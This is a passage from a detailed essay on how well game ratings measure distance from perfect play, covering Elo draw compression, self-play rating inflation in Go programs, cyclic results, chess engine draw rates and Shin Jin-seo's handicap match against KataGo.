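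The compression gets worse as engines improve. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* (2020) examined nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2,900. Equally rated engines drew between 46% and 84% of their games, and the share rose with their rating. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult engines, so many games ended in draws that ratings stagnated and no longer separated the best players. In 2021 the correspondence chess federation asked the statistician Mark Glickman for a new system, which he describes in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025). The new system lets the chance of a draw depend on the players' strength.

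Another remedy is to ignore draws. Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, suggested treating a draw as an unfinished game and playing again until one side wins. Ed Schröder replied with a rating list calculated from decisive games only. Stockfish 13, which had won 1,157 of these games and lost 46, was rated 449 points above Stockfish 11. But because this scale ignores the number of draws, a perfect player who beats an engine once in a thousand games and draws the rest would have the same infinite lead as one who wins all thousand.

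### How KataGo's ratings can pass 13,000

Since the Elo formula uses only rating differences, ratings from separate pools can't be compared. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, points out that these differences would stay the same if every player improved by the same amount. A Go forum member recalls someone complaining to Rémi Coulom, who runs a rating list for Go professionals, that top Go players had lower ratings than top chess players. Coulom replied, apparently as a joke, that he had added 1,000 points to everyone's rating.

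*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185, while one of KataGo's older networks had about 13,227. The 8,000-point difference doesn't measure relative strength, because KataGo's scale puts zero at random play and AlphaGo Zero's used a different reference point. In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, David Wu (lightvector) explains that a large gap on such a scale is a sum of many small ones. A network rated 1,150 points above another wins three games out of four against some networks, which win three out of four against others, and so on for six steps down to the weaker network. The Elo formula gives odds of about 750 to 1 for a direct match between the two, but nobody has measured those odds. Taken literally, a rating of 13,200 would mean that a random player beats the network about once in 10³³ games.

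Go also has room for many of these steps. *Humans vs. Alpha Go Zero*, a forum discussion, cites European tournament data in which one rank is worth about 50 Elo points among beginners at 15 kyu, 100 at 1 dan and 200 at 6 dan. In *Strength as error distribution* (2020), another forum member estimated the value of a rank at KataGo's level. KataGo gave Black a 44% chance of winning from the empty board and 6.2% if Black passed on the first move, a loss of about 430 points. Wu noted that this applies to KataGo playing itself. By these estimates, 100 points is about two ranks at 15 kyu but less than a quarter of a rank at KataGo's level.

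Linking two rating scales through a common opponent is also unreliable. Wang and colleagues studied a version of AlphaZero that had never played a person, so they estimated its rating on the scale for human professionals from its results against the older program Pachi and Pachi's results against people. The estimate was 3,174, 3,419 or 3,813, depending on which human results they used. The lowest figure would put AlphaZero among the top 300 people, and the highest would make it slightly superhuman.

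### Inflation in self-play ratings

Ratings from self-play can also grow much faster than strength. In *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, chut asked in 2018 how Leela Zero could have a rating of 12,000 when a version of AlphaGo had 4,700. Another member, Uberdude, answered with the results of matches against ELF OpenGo, whose network stayed the same throughout. ELF's rating came from its score against the current version of Leela Zero.

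| Date in 2018 | Leela Zero's rating | ELF's score | ELF's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 |
| 30 July | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 |
| 25 August | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 |

By 30 July, Leela Zero's rating on its own scale had risen by 1,114 points, and ELF's had risen by 882 although the program was unchanged. Relative to ELF, Leela Zero had therefore improved by only 232 points, about a fifth of its rating gain. The proportion was much the same at the end of August.

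Luck explains part of the inflation. Leela Zero adopted a new network if it won at least 55% of 400 test games against the current one, and raised the rating according to the score. A network no stronger than the current one passes this test about once in 39 tries and gains about 35 points. The project tested many candidates, so some passed by luck, and their gains were added to the rating.

Bill Spight, another participant, suspected that successive versions had also learned to beat each other while sharing weaknesses that ELF exploited. The match results can't distinguish this from luck, but closely related networks can beat each other in a circle. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, trained networks on a 7×7 board and easily found groups of three or more that regularly did so.

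KataGo's developers try to limit both problems. Their ratings come from about 2.1 million games between a variety of networks, so no single match decides a network's rating. Even so, according to KataGo's training page, the ratings may be "mildly inflated" because the networks play only each other.

### Separating skill from cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues split a table of results into a part that ratings can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. They first convert each win probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for an even match and 1.10 for a 75% favourite. A player's rating is the average of its log-odds against everyone in the pool. The difference between two players' ratings is the part of their result that comes from skill, and the remainder is the cyclic part. Ratings fit perfectly only if, for any three players, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add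 up to zero. In a pool of three where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time, they add up to 3.3 and every player's average is zero, so the results are entirely cyclic.

Their extended system, mElo, gives each player two more numbers, x and y, and predicts

log-odds of i over j = rᵢ − rⱼ + xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

If x and y are coordinates, three players spaced evenly around a circle of the right size reproduce the 75% example exactly. Balduzzi and colleagues tried the system on results between seven versions of AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. Zen formed a cycle with two of these versions, one that relied on AlphaGo's policy network and one that relied on its value network, which estimates the result.

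| Match | Actual score | Elo prediction | mElo prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. mElo's improvement is less impressive than it looks, because it used three numbers per player to describe only 28 pairings. But the cycle is real, and it involves programs that people would naturally have placed on a single scale.

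Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed Nash averaging, which removes the effect of copies. It uses a game in which two people each pick a program from the pool, and the two programs play each other. The equilibrium of this game is a mixture of programs that no other mixture beats on average, and each program's score is its average log-odds against that mixture. In the 75% circle, each program has a weight of one third. If a copy of C joins, C and its copy get a sixth each, and no program's score changes.

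Nash averaging still depends on which programs are in the pool. Before anyone had trained an adversary against KataGo, nobody could have calculated from existing programs' results how badly KataGo would lose to one. Its weights can also change a lot when the results change slightly.

Later proposals relax other assumptions. Under the Elo formula, if A scores 75% against B and B scores 75% against C, A must score 90% against C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games often have a clear order of strength without obeying this rule, and drops the requirement that predictions include an Elo rating. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds a table of which styles counter which, and *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) uses a model with a separate term for draws. These systems all aim to describe results within a pool of players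 better, but none measures the distance to a perfect player outside it.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

A high rating would be better evidence of near-optimal play if cycles became rare among strong players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles do become rare at that level in most games people enjoy. They picture strategies stacked by skill, with the width at each level showing how many beat each other in cycles. The stack is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again at the top.

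To measure the shape, they compute the equilibrium mixture from a table of results, as in Nash averaging, and call the players in it the first cluster. They remove these players and repeat the process with the rest until none are left. A cluster's place in the order measures skill, and its size measures how cyclic play is at that level. Rock-paper-scissors gives one cluster of three, while players with a strict order of strength give clusters of one.

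Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, each player fills its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. Both players then look up which identity is supposed to lose, and that player resigns. These strategies are absurd, and the proof does not show that cycles disappear among good ones.

The evidence for a narrow top comes from experiments on nine games. Eight were small, including Connect Four, 3×3 Hex, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. Each of these used about 1,000 players, generated by varying the depth and random choices of ordinary search programs, some of which tried to lose. The ninth used 900 versions of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. The largest clusters were in the middle in all nine games. In three-card Kuhn poker, however, the clusters seemed to grow toward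 the top, as one might expect in a game where optimal play requires mixing.

Records of human games show a similar spinning-top shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) groups players by rating and finds it in chess, and *JiangJun* (2023) finds it in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The chess study's grouping averages away differences in style between players with the same rating, and neither study covers play above human level.

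The attacks on KataGo revealed a cycle that the hypothesis might not lead us to expect. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the cyclic adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. The cycle includes players ranging from beginners to a program far stronger than any person. In the strictest version of the hypothesis, every strategy in one layer beats every strategy in the layers below, so all three players would have to share a layer. The clusters have to meet only a weaker condition, that a higher cluster as a whole does not lose to a lower one.

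The experiments on small board games were unlikely to find such a cycle, because none of the players had trained to beat a particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues do note that training a program to beat certain opponents can produce a very weak player that happens to beat those opponents, and that people found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

The hypothesis must hold at the very top of games like chess and Go, because a perfect player who alternates seats never loses on average and so can't be part of a cycle in which everyone loses to someone. The attacks are compatible with a narrow top if KataGo is still well below it. In that case, a program can play far better than people without having reached the narrow part. Czarnecki and colleagues know of no simple way to find the width of a real game without searching all of it.

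### Where ratings work well

Elo ratings predict results well within a pool of players. Berg checked them against 2.1 million chess games between people rated at least 2,000 and found the formula largely accurate. The biggest error came from ignoring the advantage of moving first, which is worth about 35 points. Weaker players did slightly better against stronger ones than the formula predicts, while among engines the favourites did better than predicted.

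In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the model behind Elo, in which one fixed number per player determines the chance of winning. They rejected it on all eight of their data sets, which included chess, Go, tennis and Scrabble. Elo and similar systems still predicted the next game better than more complicated ones in six of the eight. They scored predictions by a loss, where lower is better and always guessing 50% gives 0.693. In tennis, Elo's loss was 0.624, against 0.637 for the more complicated mElo and 0.682 for tracking each pair's results separately.

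The main reason is a shortage of games. Most pairs of players never meet, so a system with many numbers per player fits noise. In the data for the card game Hearthstone, which had only 27 competitors and more than 4,600 games for each, mElo did slightly better than Elo. KataGo's 958 networks have played an average of about 4,500 rating games each, so a richer system might be worth trying there. Tang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Elo's model poorly fitted games between about 200 chess programs.

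Ratings also track real progress. Leela Zero's scale exaggerated its improvement about fivefold, but the program did improve, and ELF's score against it fell from 93% to under 70% in four months. Ratings can show how far a program is from perfect play only if the pool includes a perfect player. Jones's Hex ratings included one, MoHex, and draws did not compress the scale because Hex has none. The Nim ratings of Zhou and Riis did not include a perfect player.

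## Draw rates among chess engines and the rating of a perfect player

No chess rating list includes a perfect player, but draw rates offer indirect evidence of how close engines are to one. If the starting position is a draw, as most experts believe, two perfect players would draw every game. The strongest engines already draw almost all their games with each other from the normal starting position. Some people in computer chess conclude that these engines are nearly perfect, and several have tried to estimate a perfect player's rating.

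### Games from the normal starting position

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) normally prescribes the first moves of each game, but in September 2025 it held a match of fast games without prescribed openings. Leela Chess Zero beat Stockfish by 50.5 to 49.5, as Uski (2025) reported in *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match*. Ninety-nine games were draws, and Stockfish lost the other because it ran out of time.

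Stockfish had a winning position when that happened. Members of the forum where Uski posted the result analysed the position with several engines and found a forced mate. Leela received the point, but if chess is a draw, Leela must have made a losing mistake earlier.

Two months later, Uski played Stockfish 17.1 against a newer development version, again without prescribed openings. With one minute per game and 0.6 seconds added per move, 98 of 100 games were draws. With twice as much time, all 100 were draws. In a post titled *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, Uski declared chess solved, but another member objected that nobody had come close to a serious attempt at solving it. A hundred draws also don't rule out occasional wins. If 3% of such games had a winner, a 100-game match would still be all draws about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

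According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, Stockfish's draw rate against engines of similar strength approaches 100% from the starting position or any balanced opening, especially with more time and faster hardware.

### Why organisers impose uneven openings

A match in which nearly every game is drawn gives little evidence of which engine is better. Organisers therefore start games from positions that favour one side and have the engines play each opening twice, once with each colour. Laskos estimated in *Ways to avoid "Draw Death" in Computer Chess* that when balanced openings produce more than 95% draws, unbalanced ones need only about a tenth as many games to give an equally reliable result.

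*Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* (Pohl, 2024) describes a popular collection of positions from human games in which White has a clear advantage. Ideally, each opening lies close to the border between a draw and a win. On Stockfish's evaluation scale, this border is at roughly 1.00, which the developers define as the advantage that wins half of all games between equally strong copies of Stockfish. At 0.00, nearly every game is a draw.

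If the prescribed opening gives one side too large an advantage, each engine wins with that side and the pair of games ends 1–1. An African Chess Confederation report on TCEC calls such an opening "busted". Kappe warned in *UHO Draw Death?* that these tied pairs might become the new draws as engines improved. In one event, quite a few games were decided within two or three moves after the prescribed opening.

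TCEC's final, the Superfinal, is a 100-game match. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the results, including that of the match that ended in April 2026. Stockfish won every match in this selection.

| Season | Year it ended | Opponent | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2019 | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| 20 | 2021 | Leela | 14 | 78 | 8 |
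| 22 | 2022 | KomodoDragon | 28 | 63 | 9 |
| 25 | 2023 | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| 28 | 2025 | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 |
| 29 | 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

The number of draws fell by more than half in seven years, although Chessdom reports that each season's Stockfish is clearly stronger than the one before. The drop probably happened because the openings became more uneven. We therefore can't learn much about the engines from a draw rate unless we also know which openings they played.

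### Counting mistakes in pairs of games

Uneven openings also let us prove that engines made mistakes in positions nobody has solved. Both games of a pair start from the same position, so perfect play would give them the same result. If White wins one game and the other is a draw, at least one of those results is wrong. Either the opening is a draw and Black made a losing mistake in the first game, or it is a win for White and White failed to win the second.

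A pair of games may contain no mistakes if both are draws, or if the favoured side wins both, since the opening may be a forced win. But either kind of pair could contain matching mistakes, so counting the pairs whose two games ended differently gives only a minimum for the number of pairs with mistakes.

*Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023), from My TCEC Experience, a blog that follows the competition, reports that Stockfish won nine pairs and Leela five. Details in the same blog's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) imply that Stockfish won 19 pairs and Leela five. The remaining figures follow from the total number of draws.

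| Result of the pair | Season 25 | Season 28 |
|---|---|---|
| One engine won the pair | 14 | 24 |
| Each engine won once, with the same colour | 18 | 16 |
| Two draws | 18 | 10 |

So at least 14 games in Season 25 contained a mistake that changed the result, and at least 24 in Season 28 did. One of the 24 pairs in Season 28 includes a game that Leela lost on time in a drawn position, but Stockfish won the other game normally, so the pair still contains a mistake. For Season 29, the final score alone gives a weaker minimum. Stockfish finished 18 wins ahead and could gain at most two on each pair, so it must have won at least nine pairs.

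The average game in Season 25 lasted 83 moves for each side, or about 16,600 moves in the whole match. Fourteen mistakes would be roughly one in 1,200 moves, and the true rate is probably higher. The games averaged more than four hours and were played on powerful hardware. But they started near the border between a win and a draw, where a slight inaccuracy is most likely to change the result, so the rate in ordinary games should be lower.

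Some of the mistakes came from misjudging a position for many moves. In the last game of Season 28, Leela was preparing an attack and its evaluation showed no danger, while Stockfish's evaluation increasingly favored Stockfish. By the time its evaluation dropped, Leela had given up a pawn and committed its queen and rooks to the attack, which failed. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) describes a game in which Stockfish's evaluation showed a win and Leela's was close to zero, but adds that such large disagreements have become rare.

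### Regan's ceiling

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, found a way to estimate a perfect player's rating without having one to play against. If an engine is certain to score at least a share s of the points against any opponent, the Elo formula limits how far above the engine anyone can be:

rating gap ≤ 400 × log₁₀((1 − s)/s)

In *Truth From Zero?*, written in December 2017, Regan supposed that the best engines could score at least 10% to 15% against any opponent. A 10% score corresponds to an Elo rating gap of 382 points, and a 15% score to a gap of 301. TCEC rated Stockfish at 3,226 at the time, so on that assumption a perfect player would be rated no higher than about 3,530 to 3,610. Regan gives the range as 3,500 to 3,600.

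The main reason to expect such a score is that so many chess games are drawn. An engine can score 10% by drawing one game in five and losing the rest. Stockfish had just drawn 72 of 100 games against AlphaZero, even though it lost the match badly and critics thought its settings had weakened it. Regan also describes the required result as two or three draws in 20 games, but that is a score of only 5% to 7.5%, which would raise the ceiling to between about 3,660 and 3,740.

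Regan adds that the engine must vary its moves a little. Otherwise an opponent who knew the program could repeat the same winning line in every game.

Regan returned to the question in *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of University at Buffalo seminar notes. Regan calls a strategy "top-class" if it scores at least 25% on average against every possible strategy, and considers it plausible that the best engines, with some randomness, are top-class on ordinary hardware with two hours per game plus 30 seconds per move.

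| | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score the engine is supposed to guarantee | 10% to 15% | 25% |
| Largest possible gap | 301 to 382 points | 191 points, rounded to 200 |
| Stockfish's rating | 3,226 | In the 3,600s, as the ceiling implies |
| Ceiling for a perfect player | 3,500 to 3,600 | In the 3,800s |

The allowed gap between Stockfish and perfect play shrank, but Stockfish's rating rose by more, so the ceiling rose. If the two ratings were on the same scale, the Stockfish of 2025 would already have reached or passed the 2017 ceiling. The scales may well differ, since another list already rated the top engines above 3,400 in 2017. Regan now treats the range from 3,500 to 4,000 as reasonable.

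The calculation is reliable only if the assumed score is guaranteed against every opponent. If chess is a draw and the players alternate colours, "top-class" means an exploitability of at most 0.25, which nobody has shown for any engine. KataGo would also have seemed certain to score well against anyone until an adversary held it to a score of 2.7%. Regan's assumption is safer in chess, where an engine can score 25% by drawing half its games and losing the rest, but matches against a few other engines can't establish it.

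In 2017, Regan made a second argument, using an engine to measure how much the moves of players at different levels lost on average. The average loss fell as ratings rose, almost exactly along a straight line, which could be extended to the rating at which the average error would be zero.

Newer data have made this method much less convincing. Applied to games from the second half of 2024, it gives zero error at a rating of 3,193, well below the ratings of existing engines. A different measure, how often players choose the engine's top choice, reaches 100% somewhere above 5,000. But major engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time, so perfect agreement with one of them is probably the wrong target. Regan attributes the discrepancies to the engine used for the analysis, which plays at only about 3,100 to 3,200 under the tight limits it was given. The data can't reliably measure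 players stronger than that.

### Matches with unequal time

Giving a second copy of Stockfish more time is one way to look for an opponent that beats it. In October 2021, the computer chess website Rebel ran such matches with Stockfish 14 from balanced openings. A copy with an average of 16 seconds per move scored 66.8% against a copy with one second. The faster copy's exploitability was therefore at least 0.168, which is within Regan's limit of 0.25.

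The advantage of extra time shrank as both copies got more time. The table shows the effect of each doubling, with an older engine, Fruit 2.1, for comparison.

| Seconds per move | Stockfish 14's gain in Elo | Stockfish 14's draws | Fruit 2.1's gain in Elo | Fruit 2.1's draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 38 | 84.1% | 121 | 39.2% |
| 2 against 4 | 35 | 83.4% | 114 | 38.4% |
| 4 against 8 | 15 | 88.4% | 124 | 36.4% |
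| 8 against 16 | 24 | 89.2% | 112 | 44% |

From these numbers, Stockfish seems to be approaching a limit that Fruit, rated about 1,000 points lower, is still far from. If engines often made losing mistakes in ordinary positions, a copy with twice the time should catch many of them. Yet at eight seconds against 16, the copy with 16 seconds won only about 9% of the games and lost 2%.

Part of the pattern comes from the way draws compress ratings. In the match between one and two seconds per move, the copy of Stockfish with more time won 84% of the games that had a winner, compared with 78% for Fruit. At eight seconds against 16, Stockfish's share was about 81%, but this figure is uncertain because few games had a winner. Extra time seems to help Stockfish as much as ever in games that somebody wins, but there are fewer of those games at the longer times. In the discussion that Blass started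 about ratings without draws, the engine developer Larry Kaufman wrote that the gains from extra time do not shrink on such a scale and may even grow.

Rebel concluded that engines could still improve a lot. Stockfish's later history supports this, at least for games from uneven openings.

### Extending the draw rate to 100%

Another way to estimate a perfect player's rating is to plot the draw rate against the ratings of evenly matched engines and extend the line until it reaches 100%. In *Perfect play*, an older discussion on a computer chess forum, one member did this with games from the CCRL, a large rating list for engines, using only opponents within 20 points of each other, and got about 4,400. Laskos got 4,450 by extrapolating the shrinking rating gains from extra thinking time, and thought the answer lay between 3,800 and 5,000. Another straight-line fit to draw rates gives about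 5,200. A reader of Friedel's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026) recalls getting about 3,800 by a similar method around 2010.

The estimated rating depends on the conditions of the games, so the agreement between some of these numbers is less impressive than it looks. Rebel also measured draw rates for eleven engines rated from about 2,600 to 3,700, always giving one side twice as much time. A straight line fitted to these draw rates reaches 100% at about 4,360 when the engines have one and two seconds per move, and at about 4,010 when they have eight and 16 seconds. Extra time makes the engines stronger than their listed ratings, which explains some of the difference. Openings that favor one side more heavily would raise the estimate.

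The choice of engines also affects the draw rate. In the older discussion, a curve fitted the draw rates better than a straight line, but Laskos preferred the line because many of the strongest engines were probably related. Norm Pollock, another member, recommended removing games between versions of the same engine because these versions tend to evaluate positions similarly and therefore draw more often.

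Two equally strong engines can draw every game without playing perfectly. Stockfish 17.1 and its successor drew all 100 games in Uski's test, but that doesn't show that later versions can't improve on them. Human matches are a clearer example. Wilhelm Steinitz and Johannes Zukertort drew only a quarter of their games in the 1886 world championship match, whereas more than three quarters of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches were draws. Carlsen and his opponents play better than Steinitz did, but any leading engine would beat them easily.

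In the older discussion, Uri Blass raised the further objection that two perfect players could get different ratings against the same opponents. One who picks harmless drawing moves may draw with Stockfish every time, while one who picks the most troublesome drawing moves, as Chinook tried to in checkers, would probably win more often. In the same discussion, Lyudmil Tsvetkov bet that perfect play was far above 6,000 because engines could still improve so much at evaluating positions.

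Friedel, a founder of the chess company ChessBase, puts the rating ceiling at around 4,000, arguing that a sufficiently strong player can always hold a draw. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling but doesn't show where it is.

A bound that needs no results from strong engines starts from a player who moves at random. Suppose that a game lasts 40 moves, that the random player has 35 legal moves each time, and that only one of them keeps the draw. The random player then draws with probability 1/35⁴⁰, so its expected score against a perfect player is

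½ × 1/35⁴⁰ ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻⁶³

The Elo formula turns this into a gap of about 24,800 points. In most positions more than one move keeps the draw, which would shrink the gap. But a perfect player might prolong the game, and with 64 moves instead of 40 the same calculation gives about 39,600. Even if we knew how to rate a random player on the human scale, the bound would be too high to rule out any serious estimate.

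### Mistakes that a draw can hide

Stockfish's evaluation scale suggests that the drawing margin in chess is wide. A player whose position slips from level to half a pawn worse can still usually draw. The definition of perfect play doesn't count such inaccuracies as mistakes, so an engine that makes them may still be playing perfectly. The many draws are therefore good evidence that the best engines play most ordinary games without a losing mistake.

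Draw rates are weaker evidence about difficult positions, because a game can still be drawn after one engine makes a losing move if its opponent fails to take advantage. Suppose that a losing move occurs in 10% of games and that the opponent, a similar engine, misses the win in 90% of those games. Only 1% of all games will then have a winner. If the opponent missed half of the wins instead, the same 1% would mean that losing moves occurred in 2% of games.

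Two versions of Stockfish probably miss many of the same wins. Leela works very differently, so 99 draws between Leela and Stockfish are stronger evidence of near-perfect play than 100 between two versions of Stockfish. But separately trained programs can still share a weakness. The Go programs KataGo and Leela Zero both fell for the same ring attack. Stockfish and Leela also were not trained to find each other's weaknesses. Both try to reach good positions, which may rarely be the ones their opponent misjudges.

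Games from uneven openings partly test this weak point, because they force both engines into positions they would usually avoid. In Season 28, nearly half the pairs showed a mistake. Stockfish and Leela can therefore draw almost every game from the normal starting position and still make mistakes regularly in harder positions. To exploit Stockfish, an opponent would have to reach such positions from the normal start while Stockfish chose its own moves, and nobody knows how often that is possible.

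### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players come closer than engine tournaments to a determined search for openings that lead to positions engines misjudge. They can consult engines and spend days or weeks on each move. In *Not all draws are the same*, correspondence grandmaster Nickel (2025) reports that about 98% of games in many tournaments are now draws. A tournament that began in November 2025 is testing a new tiebreak that gives partial credit to a player who finishes a drawn game with more material.

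The final of the 32nd correspondence world championship ended in 2022 after more than two years. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that Jon Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's apparent error in entering a move, and the other against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win another game and failed. Apart from these cases, the other 120 games produced one ordinary win.

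In that game, Sergey Osipov gave up a rook for a bishop on move 20 and beat Thomas Schwetlick. If chess is a draw with perfect play, Schwetlick made at least one losing mistake despite having engines and plenty of time. One decisive game in 120 is about the same rate as in the fast match between Stockfish and Leela, although the correspondence players had far more time.

This is the best evidence that losing mistakes are rare from the normal starting position when engines have enough time. But it does not directly test how exploitable an engine is, because the opponents are people who can change engines, check suspicious evaluations and avoid a line that has already lost. A fixed copy of Stockfish cannot do this. Correspondence players also rely on much the same engines, so both sides could fail to notice a position that all those engines misjudge.

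## Handicap games and the distance of Go programs from perfect play

Go games almost never end in a draw, so draw rates can't show how close Go programs are to perfect play. The score in points is a better measure, and players can also give one side a head start and adjust it one point at a time. Chess players who want to even out a game have to remove a pawn or a piece, which is a much coarser adjustment.

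### Points, komi and stones

Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi. Fair komi is the margin by which Black would win without komi if both sides played for the highest possible score and made no mistakes. Nobody has proved the value of fair komi on the full 19×19 board. In an interview in Lantz's *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse puts it at about 7.5 points and recalls that the first komi was only about 3.5.

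Komi lets us express a program's distance from perfect play in points. If a program loses to a perfect player by 10 points on average at fair komi, its distance is 10 points against that opponent. This measure works only if the perfect player tries to maximise its score, not just win.

Handicap stones give a larger advantage. In a two-stone handicap, Black places two stones before White's first move, as if White had passed once. If fair komi is 7, a pass on the first move turns a 7-point lead into a 7-point deficit, so a free move is worth about 14 points. Black also moves first without giving White komi, which is worth another half a move. A two-stone handicap is therefore worth about one and a half free moves, and each further stone adds one more.

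Engines estimate that a two-stone handicap is worth about 18.5 points when White receives half a point of komi. That makes a free move worth 19/1.5, or about 12.7 points, slightly less than the 14 that Morse uses.

| Handicap | Free moves | Points at 12.7 per move | Points at 14 per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stones | 1.5 | 19 | 21 |
| 3 stones | 2.5 | 32 | 35 |
| 4 stones | 3.5 | 44 | 49 |

The larger handicaps are rougher estimates, since extra stones need not all be worth the same.

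### The three-stone saying

Go players have long repeated that a top professional would need about three handicap stones against God, meaning a perfect player. The origin of the saying is unclear. In *Human level far below the optimum*, an older forum discussion, one member recalls that a top professional said something like "I can play God on three stones". Another thinks Otake Hideo "allegedly" said it.

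xela (2026), in *Code Name*, started a discussion in which a participant called pajaro credits Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, with a longer version. Go Seigen supposedly thought the result would be uncertain with two stones, was quite sure he would win with three, and would have bet his life on a game with four. Another participant remembers professionals claiming that they would always beat God with three stones, or perhaps four. None of them cites an interview or a book.

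Even a well-documented quotation would be weak evidence, because no professional before 2016 had played an opponent much stronger than the best humans, so nobody could check the guess. If the guess is right, those professionals were about 32 to 35 points from perfect play, or somewhat less if three stones made them sure of winning.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first and won the other two. Professionals had often played strong programs casually, but Morse considers this the first serious match between the best human and a program that everyone already knew to be superhuman.

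Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30-second overtime. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's time, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo's hardware is less certain. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* lists four RTX 3090 graphics cards, but carries a notice that an AI model wrote the text. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) calls KataGo the highest-specification Go AI in existence, but that description doesn't identify which of its networks played.

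Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). KataGo opened with a strange move, and according to Morse, Shin took it as a sign that the program was trying to trick him instead of playing the best moves. He played too defensively, then tried to compensate by starting a fight in the centre, which he lost.

In the second game, Shin chose a very long opening sequence known as the flying knife, which filled a large part of one corner. He had memorised it using KataGo's analysis, so he could keep his lead while the board filled up. KataGo recovered in the middle game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. He won by 4.5 points after almost five hours. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) describes him as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

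In the third game, Shin avoided large fights, built a strong position from the top of the board to the centre, and won by 11.5 points. Before the match, most people in professional Go thought winning even one game would be a success, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin did not use the ring attack.

### Counting the points Shin lost

Suppose Shin started the third game ahead by L points, and that Shin then lost a points compared with perfect play while KataGo lost b. The final margin was

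L − a + b = 11.5

If L was 18.5, then a − b = 7, so Shin lost 7 more points than KataGo. KataGo might have lost 1 point and Shin 8, or KataGo 20 and Shin 27. The score gives only the difference, so it doesn't show how far either player was from perfect play.

The starting lead is also an engine's estimate, because nobody has solved the position with two black stones on the board. One newspaper put the lead at about 17 points. An estimate of three komis of 7 points each, minus White's half point, would make it 20.5.

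| Assumed starting lead | Shin's extra loss in game two | Shin's extra loss in game three |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 12.5 | 5.5 |
| 18.5 | 14 | 7 |
| 20.5 | 16 | 9 |

Morse notes that 7 points is about what Black gains by moving first. Taken literally, the third game would mean that Shin could play evenly against KataGo if he took Black without komi. Morse rejects this as absurd.

One reason for doubt is that it relies on Shin's best result. Shin also lost a game, and a player who resigns normally expects to finish behind, so he had probably lost more than his whole 18.5-point lead. Counting that game as a loss of 18.5 gives an average of at least

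(18.5 + 14 + 7)/3 ≈ 13 points

This is about one free move. Three games are too few to measure the gap between Shin and KataGo under these conditions precisely, but 13 points is a better estimate of it than 7.

Shin, who was ahead, also deliberately gave up small numbers of points to simplify the position, which is sensible for a player who only needs to win. If the starting position was a win for Black and remained one throughout the third game, neither player made a value mistake by the win-or-loss definition, because Shin always kept the win and KataGo had no move that could change the result.

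### Other handicap results

KataGo might have done better under other settings. The organisers left off its special mode for handicap games, although its first move in the opening game was so unusual that Morse suspected the mode was on. Viewers who gave their own copies of KataGo much more time sometimes found different moves. The sponsors have talked about a yearly match and may allow the handicap mode and thinking on the opponent's time in the next one. In 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), Shin says he wants to try again from a less favourable position.

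Humans do worse in faster games. Tencent's program FineArt plays professionals online with the same two-stone handicap and one minute per move. Morse says that the program wins about 90% of these games, perhaps slightly fewer against the very best players, and that the professionals who win usually do so by very little.

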